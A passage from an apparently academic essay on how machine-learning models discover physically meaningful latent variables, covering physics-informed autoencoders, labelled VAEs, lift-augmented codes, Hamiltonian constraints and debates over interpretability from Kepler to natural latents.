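where $a_i$ is the decoder's answer, $a_i^*$ the correct one, and $\dim$ the number of variables that a filter transmits. Since networks cannot easily learn to count, the filters add noise to each variable, and the loss rewards large noise. A variable with enough noise is as good as blocked.

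Suppose one agent needs the mass $m$ of a particle and another needs its charge $q$. With the code $(m, q)$, each agent receives one number, so two are sent in total. With $(m+q,\ m-q)$, each agent needs both numbers, so four are sent. The second code can satisfy a penalty on correlation even though it requires twice as much communication.

The test used two particles with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and charges $q_1$ and $q_2$. The encoder received their positions over time after a collision and near a reference charge. Two decoders each had to find the angle at which a projectile must hit one of the particles to send it into a hole, an angle that depends only on that particle's mass. The other two had to do the same while the particle rolled through the other's electric field. The network used three latent variables. Two were linear in $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the third approximately followed the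 product $q_1q_2$, because no task depended on either charge separately.

The choice of tasks strongly affects which variables the model learns. If the code held $q_1q_2/m_1$ instead of $q_1q_2$, the decoder for the first particle in the field would still need only two variables, because it receives $m_1$. The decoder for the second particle would need three, because it would have to cancel $m_1$. Without that fourth task, the loss would be the same for both codes. The tasks therefore supply part of the answer, although the loss does not specify which quantities to learn. Training also requires the correct result of every experiment.

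A second test used pairs of qubits, described by the probabilities of 75 measurements. One decoder had to predict measurements on the first qubit, another had to predict measurements on the second, and a third had to predict joint measurements. The network used 15 of the 75 available latent variables, matching the number of parameters of a general two-qubit state. Three of them went to the decoder for the first qubit and a different three to the decoder for the second. Within each group, however, the variables were combinations of the qubit's usual $x$, $y$ and $z$ components, because the criterion cannot separate variables that always go to the same decoders. It also counts variables without regard to their scale or shape, so it would not favour a mass over its cube.

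### Preferences of nature or of people?

Iten and colleagues write that what makes a latent representation good is "a choice we have to make" rather than a property of a physical system. Zhang and colleagues take a similar view of their smoothness criterion, and hope it will help explain how people choose variables. The view that such preferences are choices seems right for some of them but too strong for others.

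The number of variables needed is a property of the system, since every complete code without redundancy has the same dimension. Whether a short equation exists depends on both the system and the library of candidate functions, which people choose from functions they already know. Smoothness partly reflects how things move, because most mechanical states change continuously. But a ball's velocity reverses almost instantly when it bounces, so a penalty on roughness would count against the correct variable at that moment.

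Of these objectives, usefulness for separate tasks perhaps best reflects nature. It is a physical fact that some experiments need only the mass, since a collision between uncharged bodies does not depend on charge. People still choose which experiments to run, and a different set would lead to a different code. The mixing that remains in the qubit code is at least partly appropriate, because a qubit has no preferred axes, and $x$, $y$ and $z$ are conventions physicists adopt when setting up their instruments.

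## What is gained and lost by building known physics into the code?

A general preference for short equations or smooth variables can make physically meaningful latent variables more likely, but does not guarantee them. Scientists who know more about their system can give the network part of the answer, such as the true parameters of a few examples or even the full equation of motion. This makes the meaning of the latent variables more certain, but if a latent variable matches a quantity the scientists supplied, the match is not a discovery.

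### A few labels

*Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders* (Jacobsen and Duraisamy, 2021) simulates flow through a porous medium, such as groundwater seeping through rock. Two parameters set how easily the fluid passes through each point of a square region. A VAE with two latent variables compresses the pressure and velocity fields, and ideally each latent variable would correspond to one parameter.

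Without labels, the result depended on the starting weights. Two VAEs that differed only in those weights reached nearly equal losses, −9.50 and −9.42 (lower is better), but one separated the two parameters almost perfectly and the other mixed them. Jacobsen and Duraisamy attribute this partly to the bell-curve prior, which does not change under rotation. This explanation is weaker when the parameters have very different effects on the flow, because the encoder's axis-aligned noise then favors particular axes.

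They then used a small extra network to learn the shape of the prior, so that rotating the code could change the loss. On data whose parameters formed four clusters, training with the fixed prior never produced separate variables. Training with the learned prior did in about half of 50 runs, and in the rest the code was rotated about 45 degrees away from the parameters. With three parameters instead of two, the latent variables did not line up with the parameters in any of 20 runs.

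Labels worked better. For a few simulations, Jacobsen and Duraisamy supplied the true parameters $s_j$ and added the following term to the loss, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and spread that the encoder gives for latent variable $j$:

$$\sum_j\left[\frac{(s_j-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}+\log\sigma_j\right]$$

This term penalizes the gap between the label and the encoder's estimate, relative to the encoder's uncertainty. When training also used 512 unlabeled simulations, separation became consistently good once about 1% of the samples, or roughly five simulations, had labels. With 3% to 8% labeled, independent training runs produced nearly identical codes. The other losses hardly changed, which suggests that different codes give about the same loss without labels, and that the labels determined which one the model learned.

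Because the term compares each latent variable directly with a parameter, it also fixes their order, signs and units. But two latent variables have only one angle of rotation and ten have 45, so a larger code would probably need more labels. A simulation provides these labels, but for real rock someone would have to measure the permeability in another way.

### An extra output

A label can also be a quantity that the code must predict. Fukami and Taira (2023), in *Grasping Extreme Aerodynamics on a Low-Dimensional Manifold*, simulated strong vortices hitting an airfoil at angles of attack from 20 to 60 degrees. In one case the lift rose by 714% and then fell by 656% within a moment. Their autoencoder compressed each flow field $q$, with 28,800 grid points, into three latent variables, and a small second network computed the lift $C_L$ from the same three variables. The loss was

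$$\|q-\hat q\| + \beta\,\|C_L-\hat C_L\|, \qquad \beta = 0.05$$

With a plain autoencoder, the codes for different gusts were scattered through the latent space. With the lift term, they gathered near a cone-shaped surface that nobody had specified, on which the third variable roughly followed the angle of attack. When a vortex briefly reduced the lift on a wing at 40 degrees, the code moved toward the region for 30 degrees and then returned. Engineers call this a change in the effective angle of attack, which nobody had supplied to the model.

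The lift term does not remove the freedom to reparameterize the code, because the lift network can undo an invertible change just as the decoder can. The cone must therefore come partly from what networks of this size learn easily. The flow field determines the lift, so a code that captured the flow perfectly would already contain the lift information. The lift term changes which information a three-variable code keeps, by giving more weight to the vortices that push on the wing. Fukami and Taira report that this made the reconstructed flow field less accurate than the plain autoencoder's.

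The modeler chooses how much weight to give the lift, and this choice can change how the latent variables arrange the flows. Fukami, Iwatani and colleagues (2025), in *Compact representation of transonic airfoil buffet flows with observable-augmented machine learning*, studied buffet, in which a shock wave moves back and forth over a wing near the speed of sound. A plain autoencoder with three latent variables reached an error that POD needed 85 modes to match, but it gave nearby codes to flows in which the shock was moving in opposite directions. A lift weight of $\beta = 0.05$ separated those codes and produced a trajectory with two lobes, whereas with $\beta = 0.03$ the trajectory remained a single loop. All versions reconstructed the pressure about equally well.

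The second lobe appeared when the region of separated flow near the trailing edge thickened. The loss did not include this thickness, so the code did reveal an event that nobody had specified, although separation affects the lift. However, Fukami and colleagues chose both values of $\beta$ by the same procedure, so the shape of the trajectory does not depend only on the flow.

### Measured features for each variable

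Chung and colleagues tie the latent variables to measured features, such as position or cluster size. Their method, Edwin, works on tables of probabilities $p_{it}$, where $i$ stands for a place or a cluster size and $t$ for time. It has no encoder or decoder network and approximates the table as

$$p_{it} \approx \frac{1}{\Omega_t}\exp\Big(-\sum_k Z_{tk}\,Y_{ik}\Big)$$

where $\Omega_t$ makes the probabilities at each time add up to 1. The latent variables $Z$ change only with time and the variables $Y$ only with the feature. During training, Edwin also fits a short formula for the rate of change of $Z$ and another that expresses $Y$ through the feature. The second formula is what identified $Z$ as the inverse variance in the diffusion example, without any later probing.

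The exponential form also leaves less freedom than a neural decoder. We can multiply $Z$ by an invertible matrix and adjust $Y$ to compensate, but no change in $Y$ can compensate for replacing $Z$ with $1/Z$. The variance therefore cannot be the latent variable, although it is as physical as the inverse variance. It would have been the latent variable if the designers had written the exponent as $-Y/Z$.

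Names obtained this way can still be unfamiliar. For a particle that noise pushes around while a force pulls it back to a resting point, Edwin found two variables, with $Y_1 \propto x$ and $Y_2 \propto x^2$. That describes a bell curve, and if its mean is $m$ and its variance $s^2$, then up to constant factors

$$Z_1 \propto -\frac{m}{s^2}, \qquad Z_2 \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

so the first latent variable is the mean divided by the variance.

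Chung and colleagues compared Edwin with a SINDy autoencoder on two simulated populations of neurons, using a measure called tanglement. For codes $z$ and $z'$ on two trajectories, with rates of change $\dot z$ and $\dot z'$, it is the largest value of

$$\frac{\|\dot z-\dot z'\|^2}{\|z-z'\|^2+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. The value is high when two nearby codes move in very different ways. Edwin's median was 1.08 for the first population and 0.63 for the second, against 4.58 and 2.21 for the SINDy autoencoder.

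Tanglement measures how smooth the trajectories are, not their physical meaning. Rotating a code mixes its variables but leaves every distance, and therefore the score, unchanged. The hidden dynamics in this test were linear, and for linear dynamics with eigenvalues $a \pm bi$ the score cannot fall below $a^2+b^2$ if the trajectories differ in every direction. This lower bound is 0.90 and 0.52 for the two populations, so Edwin came close to the best possible score. Chung and colleagues did not tune the autoencoders, so part of the gap may come from how the autoencoders were trained. Perhaps more important for a scientist, Edwin gave consistent equations across ten random starts, while the SINDy autoencoder's equations differed qualitatively from run to run.

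Edwin assumes that the data are nonnegative shares of a whole and that the libraries contain the right terms, which limits where it applies.

### Hamilton's equations

A scientist may know that a system conserves energy without knowing its equation of motion. Chavelli, Khoo and colleagues, in *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems*, added this kind of knowledge to the video method of Chen and colleagues. Half of their latent variables, $\tau$, stand for positions, and the other half, $\rho$, are the rates of change of the first half. In the most constrained version, another network learns an energy function $H$ that should satisfy Hamilton's equations:

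$$\dot\tau = \frac{\partial H}{\partial \rho}, \qquad \dot\rho = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial \tau}$$

These constraints are stronger than they look. Since $\rho = \dot\tau$, the first equation forces $H$ to be $\rho^2/2$ plus a function of $\tau$, and the second then says that the acceleration of $\tau$ depends only on $\tau$. Suppose that for a pendulum $\tau = f(\theta)$ for some smooth function $f$. The chain rule gives

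$$\ddot\tau = f'(\theta)\,\ddot\theta + f''(\theta)\,\dot\theta^2$$

The last term depends on the speed unless $f'' = 0$, so $f(\theta)$ must be a multiple of the angle plus an offset. The constraints therefore select the angle among variables that depend only on the arm's position. They still allow some mixtures of the present angle and velocity, such as the angle the arm will have a fixed time later, which obeys the same equation.

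In a plotted trajectory of the single pendulum, the learned variable followed $\cos 2\theta$ rather than the angle. A good code could not use exactly $\cos 2\theta$, because that function, like the two energies, does not distinguish a swing from its mirror image. Its acceleration also depends on the speed, which violates the constraint. Either the resemblance is only approximate or training satisfied Hamilton's equations only loosely. Chavelli and colleagues compared the variables with known quantities by plotting single trajectories, so there is no score to show which explanation is right.

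Their VAE versions also started with ten latent variables and kept the true number of state variables active for all five systems (2, 2, 4, 4 and 6). But the weight on the reconstruction error ranged from 7 to 80 across systems. Because the number of active variables depends on this weight, the match is weaker evidence than it would be if every system had used the same weight.

### When does a known equation determine its parameters?

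The most direct way to give a latent variable a meaning is to make it a parameter of a known equation and use a numerical solver as the decoder. *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science* (Yao, Muller and Locatello, 2024) analyzes what this approach can recover. It considers parameters that stay constant during one recording but differ between recordings, such as the mass of the object a robot arm lifts.

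| What the scientist knows | What training can recover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The form of the equation | Every parameter | Growth rate and maximum size of a bacterial population |
| Which recordings share some parameters | The shared group, up to an invertible function of the whole group | Layer thickness in a simulation of global winds |
| Neither | Nothing in general | Single recordings of an unknown system |

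The result for known equations assumes that different parameters produce different motions. In $\dot x = abx$, for example, only the product $ab$ is recoverable. Yao and colleagues tested this case on 63 standard systems and a cart that balances a pole, and recovered the parameters very accurately. They fitted each system's parameters directly, which is closer to ordinary curve fitting than to learning a code.

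When the equation is unknown, training uses pairs of recordings $x$ and $\tilde x$ that share some parameters. If $S$ is the group of latent variables reserved for the shared parameters, the loss is

$$\|e(x)_S-e(\tilde x)_S\|^2 + \|d(e(x))-x\|^2+\|d(e(\tilde x))-\tilde x\|^2$$

The first term makes the group's values match across the pair. Setting them to a constant would also achieve that, but the reconstruction terms penalize any loss of information.

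For the wind simulation, Yao and colleagues paired recordings from different places in the same run, which share the thickness of the atmospheric layer. They divided 12 latent variables into three groups of four. A classifier identified the layer thickness almost perfectly from the group reserved for it, but with an accuracy of only about 0.5 from each of the other groups. Without the pairing, the accuracy for a comparable network was about 0.6 from every group. The method therefore encoded the thickness in the intended group, but that group has four latent variables, and none of them has to equal the thickness.

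The theory assumes unlimited data, no measurement noise and no randomness in the dynamics, which is more than most experiments can offer.

### An incomplete equation and a neural network

Most known equations leave something out, and designers often add a neural network to make up the difference. Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, give the example of a pendulum with friction and an outside force, of which the scientist knows only the gravity term. Their decoder solves

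$$\ddot\theta + z_P^2\sin\theta + f_A = 0$$

where the latent variable $z_P$ should satisfy $z_P^2 = g/\ell$. The network $f_A$ has latent variables of its own, $z_A$, and should learn only the friction and the force.

The reconstruction loss does not enforce this division. If $g/\ell$ is 9.8 and the encoder gives $z_P^2 = 5$, the network can supply the missing $4.8\sin\theta$, and the decoded motion is exactly right. The physical latent variable is then wrong, and the network accounts for part of the gravity term. The guarantee for known equations no longer holds, because the sum of a known term and a flexible network does not have a known form.

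Takeishi and Kalousis add a penalty that compares the full decoder with a "physics-only" version, in which a simple baseline (zero for the pendulum) replaces the network. The penalty grows with the statistical divergence between their predictions. With $z_P^2 = 5$, the physics-only pendulum swings much too slowly and the penalty is large. With $z_P^2 = 9.8$, the two versions differ only by the effects of friction and the outside force. A second penalty ties the encoder's estimate of $z_P$ to the physical parameter. They report that the resulting models extrapolate better beyond the training data. The approach needs a physical model that is fast to solve and has a differentiable solution, which excludes many large simulators.

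*Adversarial disentanglement by backpropagation with physics-informed variational autoencoder* (Koune and Cicirello, 2025) splits the code further, for monitoring bridges and other structures. One group of latent variables feeds the physical model, one describes conditions such as temperature, and one describes damage. In one simulated case, the physical model is a beam on two simple supports with a load at an unknown position, but the beam that produces the data has a right support whose stiffness depends on temperature and damage. Fitting the physical model alone would probably explain some of the extra sagging near a damaged support by shifting the estimated position of the load.

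To keep the groups separate, Koune and Cicirello use adversarial training, in which one network learns to extract a piece of information from the code while the encoder learns to remove it. They want each group to carry as much as possible about its own influence and as little as possible about the others. The method needs measurements of the conditions, which are usually cheap, and of the damage, which may require expert inspection.

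### What wrong physics does to the code

A penalty on the network's contribution favors the parameter value that leaves the network the least to correct, and this may not be the true value. Suppose the pendulum is 1 meter long, so $g/\ell = 9.81$, and a stiff hinge, which the physical model omits, adds a restoring term $2\theta$. For small swings $\sin\theta \approx \theta$, so the pendulum moves almost as if it had no stiff hinge and $z_P^2 = 11.81$. The penalty pushes $z_P$ toward this value, because the network then has almost nothing to correct. A scientist who interprets $z_P^2$ as $g/\ell$ would calculate a length of 0.83 meters, an error of 17%.

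The reconstruction would be nearly perfect, so it would not reveal the problem. A better check is to fit small and large swings separately. The hinge and gravity respond differently to large angles, so the inferred length would change with the size of the swing, although the real length is constant. The penalty weight carries a similar risk. If it is too small, the network can model effects that the known equation should explain, and if it is too large, the known equation is forced to fit effects it does not contain.

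This particular mistake cannot arise with an unconstrained autoencoder, because its variables have no names. The user has to probe them and might discover that none tracks the length.

### Matches that were built in

Correct knowledge can also make a result look more impressive than it is. Yao and colleagues applied their pairing method to sea surface temperatures, pairing recordings from nearby places on the same latitude. They then tested whether a classifier could use the shared latent variables to distinguish tropical, temperate and polar zones. Its accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.70 for a network with the same kind of equation solver but no pairing. However, latitude defines the climate zones, so the pairing had already given the network the information needed to distinguish them. A version with pairing but no decoder, and therefore no model of the dynamics, did just as well.

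Forecasting is a fairer test because the pairing did not contain future temperatures. On the last four years of data, held out from training, the error was 0.007 with pairing and 0.024 without. The results without pairing varied by about 0.016 across three training runs, so the evidence that pairing improves forecasts is suggestive but not strong.

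## Must a meaningful variable be one that scientists already know?

A latent variable that matches no known quantity could be an artifact of training or a quantity that nobody has named yet. To tell these apart, scientists need to decide what makes a variable meaningful. Many look for short equations, but Rowan and Doostan (2025) argue in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* that this is the wrong test.

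A review of 16 works on equation discovery and symbolic regression found that all of them treated interpretability as sparsity, meaning a short formula made of familiar functions. Eight also included transparency, meaning that a reader can see how the formula behaves over a wide range of inputs. Only two included mechanism, the physical meaning of the terms. The paper that introduced the SINDy autoencoder relied on sparsity alone.

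### Short formulas that explain nothing

Rowan and Doostan imagine an experiment in which a force $F$ bends a beam and its end moves by $u$. A search for short equations finds

$$u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$$

with positive constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. An engineer recognizes the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the stiffening of a strongly bent beam. The engineer also knows not to trust the formula above $F = \lambda_1/(2\lambda_2)$, where pushing harder would bend the beam less. Now suppose that $F$ is the number of hours a student spends studying and $u$ is the student's test score relative to the average. The formula is as short as before, but it is no longer clear what the terms represent, or whether the predicted decline is an error. The engineer's understanding came from knowing about beams, and for that reason the formula taught the engineer little.

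Their second example is an equation for the concentration $c$ of a substance in a moving fluid:

$$\dot c = -a_1\,c_x + a_2\,c_{xx} + a_3\,c - a_4\,|c_x|\,c$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_4$ are constants, and each subscript $x$ stands for one derivative with respect to position. The first three terms on the right describe transport by the flow, diffusion and a chemical reaction. The last term corresponds to no known mechanism, even if the equation predicts new data well. Rowan and Doostan argue that rejecting unfamiliar terms as unphysical in advance rules out discovery.

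A long formula can be easier to interpret than a short one. One example is a formula with nested exponentials and logarithms for the energy stored in a stretched solid. The energy's role in mechanics is clear, and would be clear even if a large neural network computed it.

They therefore call a learned model interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical part of a model that they can derive, as the stored-energy formula is. Which principles count as basic depends on the field, since an engineer may start from thermodynamics while a statistical physicist derives it.

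### From equations to latent variables

Latent variables provide a real example of the switch from beams to studying. The equation $dZ/dt = -Z^2$ describes both a diffusing substance and growing clusters of particles. The equation meets the definition for the diffusing substance because scientists can derive it from the diffusion equation. But they first have to know that $Z$ is the inverse variance, which they learn from Edwin's second formula.

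Most autoencoders have no such formula, only an encoder network. Rowan and Doostan see little hope that anyone will derive the kind of expression a neural network computes. If they are right, a short equation for latent variables does not amount to a short law, because its variables are still defined by a long expression that nobody can derive. Rowan and Doostan also criticize one group for calling latent equations interpretable without saying how to interpret the latent space.

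The definition is also too broad. For a pendulum with angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, the equation of motion for the mixture $v = \omega + c\sin\theta$ follows from Newton's laws by the chain rule, so a model in terms of $\theta$ and $v$ is as derivable as the usual one. The same is true after any smooth invertible change of variables, so derivability gives no reason to prefer angular velocity to the mixture. Derivability can show that a model agrees with physics, but not that a single latent variable has a simple relation to a physical quantity.

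### Kepler before Newton

Researchers in equation discovery often cite Kepler's laws as their ideal, but Rowan and Doostan use the same example against them. Under Kepler's third law, published in 1619, the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of half the long axis of its orbit. His laws were short and accurate, but he did not know why they held. Newton derived them about 70 years later from his mechanics and the inverse-square law of gravity, and by this definition they became interpretable only then.

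Astronomers could not yet explain Kepler's laws, but they knew what a period and a distance were. With an unnamed latent variable, scientists must work out what the quantity is before they can ask why it obeys its equation. Kepler's example is therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar variables than about unexplained laws.

Hogg and Villar (2024) also offer a different reading of the history in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* They say that the older Ptolemaic model predicted the planets' motions equally well, and that scientists preferred Kepler's because it fitted other ideas, such as a Sun-centered system and, later, Newtonian gravity. On this account, a theory can gain support from its connections to other ideas before anyone derives it.

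#### Is a later derivation enough?

A newly found basic principle cannot meet the definition, because there is nothing more basic to derive it from. Rowan and Doostan accept this consequence and limit interpretable equation discovery to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, which is work on technical problems within an accepted framework. Newton's contemporaries found his principle of gravitational attraction hard to accept. Huygens called it absurd, and Leibniz tried to explain it by a fluid-like aether.

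They still see value in short formulas, because scientists may later be able to derive them. This is a good answer for laws like Kepler's, but it does not help with the principle itself, as they acknowledge when they restrict the argument to expressions that scientists derive. Physicists did eventually derive Newton's law of gravity from general relativity, but they had good reason to accept it long before, because Kepler's laws and much else followed from it. A new principle is better judged by what scientists can derive from it, and the same test would suit an unnamed variable that gave short, accurate laws in several different systems.

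Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI Noether*, tested how far a computer can carry out the later derivation. Their program takes a law and an incomplete list of axioms, all written as polynomial equations. It finds the values that satisfy all the equations, splits this set of values into its simplest pieces, and checks whether any equation defining a piece would imply the law if added to the axioms.

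For Kepler's third law, they considered two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, circling their center of mass at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$. They removed the formula for gravity. In suitable units, the remaining axioms give $Fp^2 = m_2d_2$ for the force $F$ and period $p$, and $m_1d_1 = m_2d_2$ for the center of mass. Let $D = d_1 + d_2$. Kepler's law is then $G(m_1+m_2)p^2 = D^3$, and eliminating $p$ gives

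$$F = \frac{G\,m_2d_2(m_1+m_2)}{D^3} = \frac{G\,m_1m_2}{D^2}$$

because $d_2(m_1+m_2) = m_1D$. The program returned this formula, Newton's law of gravity, as its only candidate.

When the researchers removed one axiom at a time from nine physical theories, the program recovered nearly all of them. When they removed two or three at once from six of the theories, it succeeded in 37 of 100 cases. For Kepler's law it succeeded in five of ten, but in only one of the six where the gravity formula was missing along with something else. It failed in the case closest to Kepler's own position, where all three axioms that mention force were removed. The program can only combine variables that the axioms or the law already contain, so it could not have introduced force. A later derivation is therefore realistic when one statement about familiar quantities is missing, but allowing for one is not enough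 when a latent variable stands for a new concept.

### Understanding the form, or knowing what it refers to

Gambhir and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by using two terms. Interpretability is the ability to understand or approximate how a model works inside. Explainability is the ability to connect that understanding to existing knowledge in the field. Rowan and Doostan's "interpretability" is closer to what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability, but stricter because it requires a derivation.

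With two terms, a new principle can be interpretable at once and explainable later. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of a search for formulas that finds an unexpected term in the gravitational potential:

$$V(r) = -\frac{GMm}{r} + \frac{\alpha}{r^3}$$

Newton could have followed this formula easily. He would then have had to decide whether the search had kept an unnecessary term, the model was unreliable, or his theory was incomplete. General relativity does add a term of this form for a planet with a given angular momentum. Physicists also use formulas they can follow but not explain. For example, they took the shape of the density profile of dark matter halos, the clumps of unseen matter around galaxies, from simulations.

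The two definitions, and the stricter demand for a derivation, can give different answers for the same case:

| Case | Can people follow its form? | Can they connect it to known physics? | Can they derive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's laws in 1619 | yes | partly, since the quantities were known | no |
| Kepler's laws after Newton | yes | yes | yes |
| Density profile of dark matter halos | yes | partly | no |
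| Neural network for the energy in a stretched solid | hardly | yes | no, but it is part of a derived model |
| Pendulum code $(\theta, v)$, formula for $v$ unknown | no | no | not yet |
| Pendulum code $(\theta, v)$, formula for $v$ known | yes | yes | yes |

The last two rows describe the same code. Only the scientists' knowledge has changed, for instance because a search using the encoder's gradients found the formula. Whether people can interpret a variable therefore depends partly on what they know, and it can change without retraining the model.

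#### When prediction is the only aim

Some uses may not require meaningful variables. Hogg and Villar say that in machine learning "only the data exist". Practitioners judge a model by its predictions on held-out data and do not mind if its internal variables differ between trainings. Natural scientists usually care most about quantities they cannot observe directly. The discovery that the universe is expanding mattered because it revealed something about the universe's age and history, and Hogg and Villar doubt that anyone would have cared if Hubble and Humason had instead announced a neural network that predicted the redshifts of new galaxies. Wetzel and colleagues similarly argue that if scientists had an oracle whose predictions were always right, they would still want it to explain them.

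Engineers who only need a fast substitute for a flow simulation can reasonably leave the substitute's latent variables unnamed if they know where it is accurate. But Hogg and Villar warn that such substitutes amplify confirmation bias. Scientists who rerun the full simulation only when the substitute's results surprise them will miss errors that match their expectations.

### Physics already uses many coordinate systems

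Unfamiliar variables are not necessarily a fault, even in a code meant for understanding. Astronomers can describe a planet by three position coordinates and three velocities, or by six orbital elements, such as the size and tilt of the orbit. Either set determines the motion. The orbital elements are convenient because five of the six stay constant if no other body disturbs the planet, but neither set is more correct.

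*Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) describes coordinates and units as the investigator's choices. Nature does not depend on these choices, so a correct law must hold under any of them. The paper calls this kind of symmetry passive and includes reparameterizations in it. Passive symmetries hold by definition, unlike the finding that the laws of physics are the same at every place and time, which experiments could contradict. By this standard, the pendulum code $(\theta, v)$ is as valid as $(\theta, \omega)$. It would be a mistake to treat a property of one axis, such as the exponent of a power law in a latent variable, as a property of the system.

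Familiar variables have practical advantages, however. An engineer can set the angle of attack and measure it with an instrument. A particle's mass is useful in many experiments, and the same idea motivates training a latent code to serve several agents with different tasks. But convenience partly reflects the available tools. Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, argues that scientists should justify their variables by the limits of the available measurements and modeling techniques, which he calls the "tyranny of availability". A network also depends on available measurements, since it learns from what instruments recorded.

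#### Two correct theories of the same motion

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (*Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, 2025) studied whether networks trained on the same physics arrive at the same theory. For each system, their network learns one function of position and velocity, then predicts the acceleration from a weighted sum of 172 terms built from that function's derivatives. The weights are the same for every system. The terms include those needed for Hamilton's equations, which start from the energy, and for Lagrange's equations, which start from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Both are standard, correct formulations of mechanics.

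One trained network accurately predicted the motion of a mass on a spring but gave significant weight to 42 terms, although the correct equation needs only one. As Fu and colleagues added more systems, networks with different random starts became more alike, and the theories they learned shifted from resembling Hamilton's to resembling Lagrange's. Fu and colleagues suggest that Lagrange's is the only remaining accurate description that the network could express.

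More varied data seem to have narrowed the choice. But the preference for Lagrange's equations probably depends on the networks receiving velocities as inputs. Hamilton's equations use momenta, which in systems such as the double pendulum are more complicated than a mass times a velocity. With momenta as inputs, Hamilton's equations would describe the same systems correctly.

#### Tests that ignore the choice of variables

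If many codes are valid, a test should not penalize a network for using an unfamiliar one. Vafa and colleagues train a network further on many small, made-up tasks whose answers depend only on the state of a system. They then check whether it gives the same answers for inputs with the same state and different answers for inputs with different states. The names and coordinates of the states do not matter. On the board game Othello, a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves gave matching answers for identical positions 70% of the time, compared with 71% for one without that training. Such networks tended to group positions that had the same legal next moves even when the boards differed, which is enough to choose a legal move but not to identify the board.

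The method still needs a scientist to propose the states. When the states are continuous, it also depends partly on the choice of coordinates. For planetary orbits, the made-up answers were linear functions of masses, positions and velocities, and such functions are usually not linear in other coordinates.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which variables will carry over to any other model that makes the same predictions. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of an observation and $\Lambda$ a latent variable. They require that

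$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda) = P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Under the first condition, $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Under the second, either part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. If both hold, we can compute $\Lambda$ from the latent variables of any other model that predicts the same observations and meets the first condition. The second condition is necessary for this because another model could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its latent variable, and we would then have to compute $\Lambda$ from that part alone.

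The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Two distant regions have the same temperature, and once it is known, the details of one region give no further information about the other. A future theory of the gas would therefore still determine the temperature, even if it used other variables. If these conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

The angle of a pendulum roughly meets both conditions if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are pictures of the upper and lower halves of the arm, with separate camera noise. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are instead successive frames, angular velocity does not meet them, because it cannot be determined from either frame alone. The theorem guarantees only that some function recovers the variable from another model's code. That function could be as complicated as a neural network, so two models can share a concept even if users of each model would not recognize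 the other's latent variables.
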